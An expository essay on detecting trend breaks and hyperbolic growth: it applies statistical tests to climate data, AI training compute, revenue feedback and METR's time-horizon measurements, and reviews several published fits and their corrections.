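In the simplest model of persistence, each error is φ times the previous one plus a new random term. A long series of n observations then gives about as much information about its average or trend as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent observations. With φ = 0.5, thirty observations are worth about ten independent ones. Standard errors that ignore the persistence are then too small by a factor of about 1.7, so an apparent t-statistic of 3 should be about 1.7.

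Beaulieu and colleagues show this effect in a temperature record that starts in 1850. When they assumed independent errors and let the lines jump, they found several breaks after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. When they allowed for persistence, they found no break after the early 1970s. The same problem arises if an analyst turns a frontier series into daily data by copying the current record forward until the next one. A thousand daily values produced this way may come from only ten model releases.

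The most extreme kind of persistence is a random walk, in which shocks never fade. If a recession lowers output by 3%, output stays 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. If shocks do fade, output returns to a fixed trend. Economists distinguish the two cases with tests for a "unit root", the technical name for permanent shocks. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if a series always returns to its trend but the trend has a single break, the standard tests can't rule out permanent shocks, even with unlimited data.

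The reason is that a single straight line fitted to a broken trend runs above the data for a long stretch and below them for another, so each error closely resembles the last. In the test, this pattern counts as a sign of permanent shocks. Perron allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash in a set of long US economic series, and for a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock in postwar output. With these breaks included, most series no longer appeared to have permanent shocks. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the two dates as given. The objection is fair because both dates are famous for what happened to the economy, and critics later made the same objection about 1995.

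The opposite mistake is also possible, because a random walk can drift upwards for years and look like a trend that has changed pace. Roodman's model of world output includes lasting shocks of this kind, so a century of lucky shocks in a simulated history could easily look like an industrial revolution. One precaution is to simulate series from each model, including its shocks, and count how often the whole procedure finds a break that isn't there.

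Epoch AI ran a check like this on its own search for breaks. In artificial benchmark data with no acceleration, the search detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. It counted any slope ratio above a threshold as an acceleration and did not correct for having searched for the break date. When the slope in the artificial data did double, the search usually detected the change within two or three months. A detected break is a reason to look more closely, which is how Epoch AI recommends using it, but it is weak evidence on its own.

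### Looking for more than one break

A series might have several breaks, and trying every combination of dates soon becomes slow as the number of breaks grows. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an efficient method. It first fits every stretch of consecutive observations separately and stores the error of each fit. For 54 observations there are 1,485 such stretches. It then uses the stored errors to find the best division into two pieces, three pieces and so on, without refitting.

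Hansen also describes a shortcut in which the analyst finds one break, splits the series there, and tests each part for another. Only the last break may matter for a forecast, so the analyst can keep splitting the most recent part until the test detects no further break.

This search can help identify a hyperbola, which has no true breaks, though a single break describes it badly. With enough data, the search will keep adding breaks, each followed by a steeper slope, and the stretches between them will get shorter. If a series has one true break, the search should stop at one. Estima, a maker of statistical software, notes in its documentation that the standard method can't require the lines to meet at a break, so it can't fit a trend that changes slope without jumping. Fitting that kind of trend needs a different search.

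### What the next points should show

On a logarithmic scale, the slope of a hyperbola keeps rising, while the slope after a single break stays constant at its new value. The hyperbola's slope is 1/(δ(T − t)), so its reciprocal, δ(T − t), falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date, T. For a series with one upward break, the reciprocal is flat, steps down once and is flat again. Plotting the reciprocal is a simple way to distinguish the two, although slopes estimated from a few points are noisy and their reciprocals are noisier.

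Until those later points arrive, both curves can fit better than a straight line. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf tested a quadratic and a single break on global temperatures since 1970, after removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun. Both did fit better, with over 98% confidence for the quadratic and over 99% for the break. But in NASA's data the quadratic gives a current warming rate of 0.27°C per decade and the broken line gives 0.36, and rejecting the straight line did not establish which was right. A trend fitted to a moving ten-year window agreed better with the break.

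They also refitted the break without 2023 and 2024, the two hottest years. It remained significant at the 95% level in two of the five temperature datasets. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, reports "some evidence for acceleration" and calls for better ways to predict what comes next.

The number of later points needed depends on how fast the slope is rising compared with the noise. Let s be the present slope and R the number of observation intervals left before the singularity. Under a hyperbola, the slope rises by about g = s/R in the next interval. If errors are independent and typically of size σ, then an analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% test needs m points after the break, where

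m(m² − 1)(m² − 4)/180 ≥ (5.6σ/g)²

The left side measures how clearly m evenly spaced points reveal a curve, and it grows roughly with the fifth power of m.

| Noise divided by rise in slope per interval (σ/g) | Points needed after the break |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 19 |

Suppose the slope after the suspected break is 2 per interval, the noise is 0.5, as in the scattered series, and the hyperbola has its singularity 20 intervals away. Then g is 0.1 and σ/g is 5, so the table gives 11 points. The table assumes the slope rises steadily, but a hyperbola steepens faster as it approaches its singularity, so a test using the exact curve needs only nine. With four observations a year, nine points take two years to collect, and by then the supposed singularity is three years away instead of five.

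These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the size of the noise and when the break happened. Doubling the noise raises the number of points needed by about a third, and persistent errors with φ = 0.5 raise it by about a quarter. A later singularity also makes the test harder, because the slope rises more slowly.

Reducing noise can help as much as waiting. Before Foster and Rahmstorf removed the natural fluctuations from the temperature data, neither of their tests reached 95% confidence. In Epoch AI's simulations, raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

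Detecting even the first change of slope can take many years of data. Beaulieu and colleagues calculate that, with data up to 2023, the warming rate after 2012 would have had to be 107% higher than before for the change to be detectable. By 2040, a 40% increase would be enough. Short windows are also misleading about slowdowns. *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged “hiatus” in global warming* examined the trend as it would have appeared in every year from 1984 to 2014. With at least 17 years of data, the warming was always statistically significant. With only a few years, an apparent pause appeared repeatedly.

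Sometimes the first new observation is informative. In the ten-point example, an eleventh value near 15 would be strong evidence against the straight line, the quadratic and the hyperbola, all of which predict less than 13. A value near 11 would suggest that the tenth point was due to chance. A value of 12.5 would rule out the break at the ninth point but none of the other three curves, since their predictions differ by only about twice the noise.

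A forecaster who can't wait can average the estimates with and without a break. Hansen (2009) recommends this in *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break*, using weights that depend on the value of Andrews's test statistic. In the ten-point series, the trimmed test gives little support for a break, so most of the weight would go to the straight line.

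## Trend breaks in the computing power used for AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers often publish enough about a model's design, or about the chips used and the training time, for outsiders to estimate its training compute to within a factor of two or three. The estimates cover models going back to the 1950s, making this one of the longest numerical records in AI. Analysts have found that growth sped up around 2010 or 2012, that very large models formed a separate trend from 2015, and that growth slowed around 2018.

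### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered 15 well-known results from 2012 onwards. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in October 2017, used the most compute. It took 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The best-fitting exponential doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems, dating back to 1959, to its chart. Their compute had doubled only about every two years, so the chart now showed two eras with a break around 2012. That date partly reflects how the dataset grew, because the original points began in 2012, but the break is much too large to be an artefact. At the old rate, compute would have risen only about sevenfold over the period the original points covered.

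OpenAI attributed the speed-up mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought the trend could last several more years. Two months later, Carey (2018) estimated how long it could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million, and the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach $200 billion, about 1% of US output, in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend by another three or four years. It could continue much beyond a decade only if the economy also grew tenfold a year.

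The trend OpenAI had reported stopped almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. The language model GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier rate, it would have taken over 500 times as much. After examining the costs, Lohn and Musser (2022) concluded in *AI and Compute* that the old rate clearly would not last.

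### Three eras and two Go programs

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems and divided them into three trends:

| Trend | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
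| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Moving the first break from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time of the second era by only about a tenth of a month. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then. They see no jump in computing power where the two trends meet.

The large-scale trend is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that selected the same models. A looser threshold raised the number of models from 20 to 32 and the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slope changed little. It is less clear whether these models form a separate category. The researchers argue that large companies had started spending on a new scale, but add that they are "not confident" in the distinction.

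They also tried to reproduce OpenAI's result. For 31 models from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. For the 62 models after that, it was 4.5 months. A single line fitted to the whole period gave 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the two separate lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as many. Leaving out the large-scale models shrinks this drop to fivefold.

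Two of those models have an unusually large effect on the slope of the trend lines. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master and held the record for almost four years. These systems made OpenAI's trend line steeper because they came near the end of its data, but by 2022 they were near the start of the large-scale era and made that era's line flatter. Jeanne Calment had the same kind of effect on the lifespan data.

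A trend fitted only to record-setting models is especially sensitive to individual models. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero kept several later models off the list of records, so removing the two raises the number of records after 2016 from seven to nine. In Sevilla and colleagues' table, the doubling time then falls from 8.5 to 7.5 months, although they give the doubling time with both models included as about a year in the text. They advise against fitting trends to records because of this sensitivity.

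### A slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, later tripled the number of estimates and replaced the hand-picked category with a simpler one, frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the growth in their compute at 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a line with a slowdown in 2018 fits better. The break could fall anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. Growth after it is 4.2-fold a year without the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3-fold with them. If the line is also allowed to jump at the break, growth after it is 4.8-fold without them and 4.4-fold with them.

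Growth in the computing power used for AI slowed, but the estimated size of the slowdown depends on how two Go programs are treated and which formula is used. Epoch AI suggests, without confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier suggested chip shortages, the difficulty of splitting a model across many machines, limited budgets and unpublished models as explanations.

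Language models followed a similar path later. Their compute grew about 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but among the ten largest the rate fell to about fivefold after mid-2020. Much of the earlier speed came from catching up with the biggest models of other kinds, which they had done by then.

The period after GPT-3 tests the older trends. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 gives a wide range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest model at the end of 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, falls within that range, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations according to Epoch AI. Extending OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given a figure about 30 times too high.

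### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. This is faster than the growth estimated after the supposed 2018 slowdown, though the two estimates cover different models and dates. Estimates for the most recent models are sparse because companies publish less than they used to.

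Chip sales are a better guide to the last three years. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

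According to Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 71,000 H100 chips in the second quarter of 2022, 77,000 in the last quarter of that year and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Sales barely grew in the second half of 2022, then rose nearly sixfold over the next year. A curve fitted to those two years would have bent sharply upwards, shortly before growth slowed in 2024.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from the hardware doing more agent work per unit of raw computing power. A comparison over one year can't show whether that growth is accelerating.

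### Exponentials against a hyperbola

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis is the only one of these studies that fitted a hyperbola. It compared the curves by BIC, where lower is better:

| Data | Exponential | Exponential with one change of slope | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,354.5 |
| Ten largest | 239.3 | 201.4 | 276.1 |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 222.4 | 201.5 | 261.6 |
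| Language models | 682.7 | 693.2 | 693.3 |
| Ten largest language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 169.9 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | 186.2 | 160.1 | 193.9 |

The plain exponential did better than the hyperbola in every series. In the series covering all notable models, the gap was small, and the hyperbola did better in 24% of the resampled datasets that Epoch AI used to check the result. It also predicted held-out models very slightly better. Epoch AI therefore does not rule out acceleration in that series.

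The general hyperbola from the first section can approximate an exponential if its singularity is very far away. It should then trail the exponential on BIC only by the penalty for one extra constant, which is less than seven points for any sample under 1,000. A gap of 37 points means that Epoch AI either used a less flexible hyperbola or did not find the best-fitting one. The result is evidence against a strongly curved hyperbola but is little evidence against a gently curved one. The slowdown among the largest models is better evidence against hyperbolic growth, because hyperbolic growth never slows down.

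Growth looks more hyperbolic over a longer period, since doubling times fell from about 21 months before 2010 to about six months afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this could reflect smooth acceleration. But a hyperbola that matched both periods would reach its singularity around 2028, and its doubling time would average two to three months between 2020 and 2026. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020. Its sample differs from Sevilla and colleagues', but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

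### Budgets, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. The product of the two, 5.2, almost exactly matches the annual growth in training compute. About three quarters of the doublings in compute therefore come from higher spending. Spending can speed up when a product succeeds or slow down when a lender withdraws funding, so we should expect trend breaks in both directions.

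Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Their length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If they did not compensate with more chips, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

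The leading companies have also been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

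For computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would exceed today's world output by about 2034. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, and Carey reached a similar conclusion in 2018. The capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Outside money can fill the gap for a while, and Epoch AI judges in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop Anthropic.

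Physical supply also limits the growth of computing power. In 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The leading AI supercomputers doubled in performance every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million US homes, takes about two years to build.

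### What revenue feedback would require

Compute could still grow hyperbolically if it paid for its own expansion at an increasing rate. Let C be the amount of compute AI companies have, R their yearly revenue, s the share of revenue they spend on new compute, and p the compute that a dollar buys. Ignoring chips that wear out,

dC/dt = spR

If s and p are constant and revenue (R) is proportional to compute (C), growth is exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires R to be proportional to C^(1+δ), with δ above zero, so each doubling of compute must more than double revenue. With δ = 0.1, a doubling of compute would raise revenue by 114%. A nine-month doubling time would then shrink to 8.4 months, then 7.8, and the curve would reach its singularity in about eleven years.

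A rising growth rate alone would not show that growth is hyperbolic. If chips got cheaper at a steady percentage rate, p would rise and growth would speed up even with δ = 0, but compute would stay finite at every date. Companies can also speed up growth temporarily by borrowing or spending a larger share of revenue.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. From this effect alone, combined growth would level off at tenfold a year. But Anthropic's own growth also sped up. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important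 number*, report that its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year while its revenue has grown tenfold, so each doubling of spending came with roughly a threefold rise in revenue. Hyperbolic growth requires this kind of relation, but better algorithms and customers won from competitors could also produce it. The effect of revenue on compute looks weaker, because Anthropic's compute spending grew much more slowly than its revenue, and the number of chips sold worldwide each quarter shows no acceleration since 2024.

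Scarcity further weakens that path. An analysis in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026. When extra revenue pushes up prices, each dollar buys less compute, so p falls.

If companies had to build each data centre and earn money from it before they could fund the next, every round would take at least two years, and Ord's proof about minimum round times would rule out a singularity. Investors can shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives, but they would have to advance ever larger sums at ever shorter intervals.

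## Hyperbolas fitted to the length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely cited measure of what AI models can do is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model is expected to complete about half the time. It rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. Analysts have fitted an exponential, a hyperbola and an S-curve to largely the same data, and the three curves give very different forecasts.

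### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times, but for some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

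ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These horizons imply a β of about 0.8, at which GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

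METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, and that AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be.

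### A faster trend since 2024

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again:

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

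The first figure in the last column uses old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold growth. We would expect doubling times to shorten as the starting date moves later if growth were hyperbolic, but also if there were a single break in the trend.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 and raised those of recent models. The new trend is based on only 11 record-setting models. Estimates over short periods are also unreliable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Both are longer than the 109 days METR later found for the whole period since 2024 on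 the same tasks.

METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026. A penalty on β had made the curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, somewhat exaggerating growth. The figures in the table predate the correction.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed human attempts and the uncertainty in each human time, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change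 the slope. The reanalysis could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's update that month gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

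### A hyperbola with a singularity in 2025 or 2026

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to the horizons:

H = C/(T − t)^q

This is the general hyperbola from the first section, with q = 1/δ. The contributor tried several values of q and found a different singularity date for each. The last column shows how long the curve takes to go from month-long tasks to tasks of any length.

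| q | Singularity date | From one month to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The contributor preferred values up to 3, partly because the corresponding constants in physics are usually close to 1, and partly on the assumption that an AI able to do month-long tasks would be able to do any task within a few months. The third date happens to be two days after von Foerster's doomsday.

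Much larger values of q fit the data better, with the error falling until q reached 40. At q = 40, each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the one before, so the curve is almost an exponential. The growth rate of this hyperbola is q/(T − t). If the data fix the recent rate at about 1.8 a year, each extra unit of q delays the singularity by a little over six months, as the table shows, so q = 40 would put it around 2047. The dates in 2025 and 2026 therefore came mostly from the limit on q.

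### The correction

The original post reported that a hyperbola with q = 1 had a third of the exponential's error. Another contributor read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms.

The post then compared the curves by their squared errors in the original units, which give the most weight to the longest horizons. This favoured the hyperbola, because only the hyperbola, not the exponential, had been fitted to do well on this measure.

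The critic refitted both curves each way:

| Fitted to | Exponential, total error | Hyperbola with q = 2, total error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Logarithms of horizons | 1.29 | about 6.9 |

The original comparison set an error of 1.29 for the exponential against 0.209 for the hyperbola. When the two curves are treated equally, the exponential fits better both times. An earlier comment by the same critic gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141. The later figure of 0.209 matches the critic's statement that the exponential did about twice as well, but the exponential fits better with either figure. The first contributor accepted the correction and added it to the top of the post.

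The critic did not conclude that growth would stay exponential. An exponential of an exponential fitted about as well and implied much faster growth. An S-curve had a lower error, partly because it had an extra constant, and implied much slower growth.

### What the next models did

The two posts give the constants needed to calculate what each curve predicted for later models. All these curves pass close to GPT-5's 2.3 hours in August 2025.

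| Model | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hyperbola, q = 3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.6 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 7.7 hours | 200 hours | 21 hours | at least 16 hours |

The hyperbola with q = 1 had already reached infinity before the first of these models came out. The one with q = 3 fitted the earlier data worse than the exponential did, but it predicted all three horizons better. The exponential's predictions were too low partly because the change of tasks in January 2026 raised several recent horizons. Even so, anyone checking in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have thought the hyperbola with q = 3 was predicting well.

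The hyperbola then reached infinity on 15 November. METR published its update five days later, and Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. The old exponential gives 24 hours for that date, which is too low but far closer than infinity. A faster exponential, starting from GPT-5's horizon and doubling every 3.6 months, is closer still, at about 44 hours.

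In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a forecast that allowed for both the old pace and the new one. The median task length was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By March, Cotra (2026) thought this was far too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November estimate was close to the upper end of the January forecast.

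### When a test runs out of long tasks

A singularity date for time horizons is harder to check than one for population. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By the spring of 2026 it had few left, and its longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. It had timed people on 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of that length at least some of the time. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

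When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The hyperbola with q = 2 had reached infinity two days earlier. Even if a model had been able to do software tasks of any length, the test could have shown only that its horizon was beyond the range of the tasks. Mythos Preview's result was compatible with a horizon of 20 hours or 2,000, so it provided little evidence for or against the curve.

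The November update is a better test because METR added much longer tasks. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These failures might have little to do with task length, so a model's horizon could become extremely long on software tasks that a program can score while the model still fails at much shorter tasks that require judgment.

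Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025, and reached the opposite conclusion from the hyperbola's author. Their curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon would grow by less each month. They wanted to show that METR's data could also support a plateau, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

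The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms, so the comparison has the same flaw as the LessWrong post. Ge and colleagues warn that the errors are not directly comparable. METR objects to S-curves because their early part looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

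An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's best horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 minutes in July, so a turning point in early June implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR had estimated 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 in December, before the paper came out. The interval for that estimate included the ceiling, but within weeks of the paper's publication, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was entirely above it, contradicting the simple S-curve.

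Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the two turning points fall in November 2024 and June 2026. While one ability levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing almost exponentially. The model plausibly explains how separate advances could look like one steady trend.

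The second model stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then falls below it. According to Cotra, the original trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon of about 40 hours in November is well above that, so the predicted slowdown had not begun. However, Ge and colleagues allow for new breakthroughs that would keep growth going, which makes this model difficult to refute.

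### A singularity on a Tuesday

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. The post is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but its tests are more careful than those in many serious forecasts.

The measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv. When Pedersen looked for the singularity date that best fitted all five, the result was always the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well.

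Pedersen therefore searched for a best date in each series separately. Only the count of papers had one, on a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series moved the date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other made no difference. The joke was that researchers' excitement was heading for a singularity while the machines improved at a constant rate. Pedersen later corrected three MMLU scores, which did not change the date.

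Even the count of papers is weak evidence for a hyperbola, because it could have grown exponentially. Pedersen's method distinguishes a curve that bends upward from a straight line, but an exponential also bends upward, so some hyperbola with a finite date will fit it better than a line does.

The four other series are also poor evidence of constant progress. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the Copilot series had only two points, which a hyperbola with two free constants fits perfectly. Pedersen acknowledges both problems. Later measurements contradict the claim that machines are improving at a steady rate, at least in software, where Epoch AI also found an acceleration. The predicted date is still eight years away, so it can't be tested yet.

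### The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Fitting a curve to time horizons makes sense only if a doubling means roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, requiring that longer tasks not be easier on average.

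The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI models was close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this set is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

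Steady progress can look like a speed-up if difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths. Suppose a model's ability rises at a constant rate that doubles its time horizon every six months on most of the scale. Going from 2 minutes to 32 takes four doublings, which would normally take two years. If difficulty rises over that range only as much as it usually does over one doubling, the model crosses it in six months. Its horizon then seems to accelerate sharply at 2 minutes and slow down again at 32.

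The best models crossed the easy part of the scale between March 2023, when GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore starts in that easy part, which might seem to explain the faster doubling.

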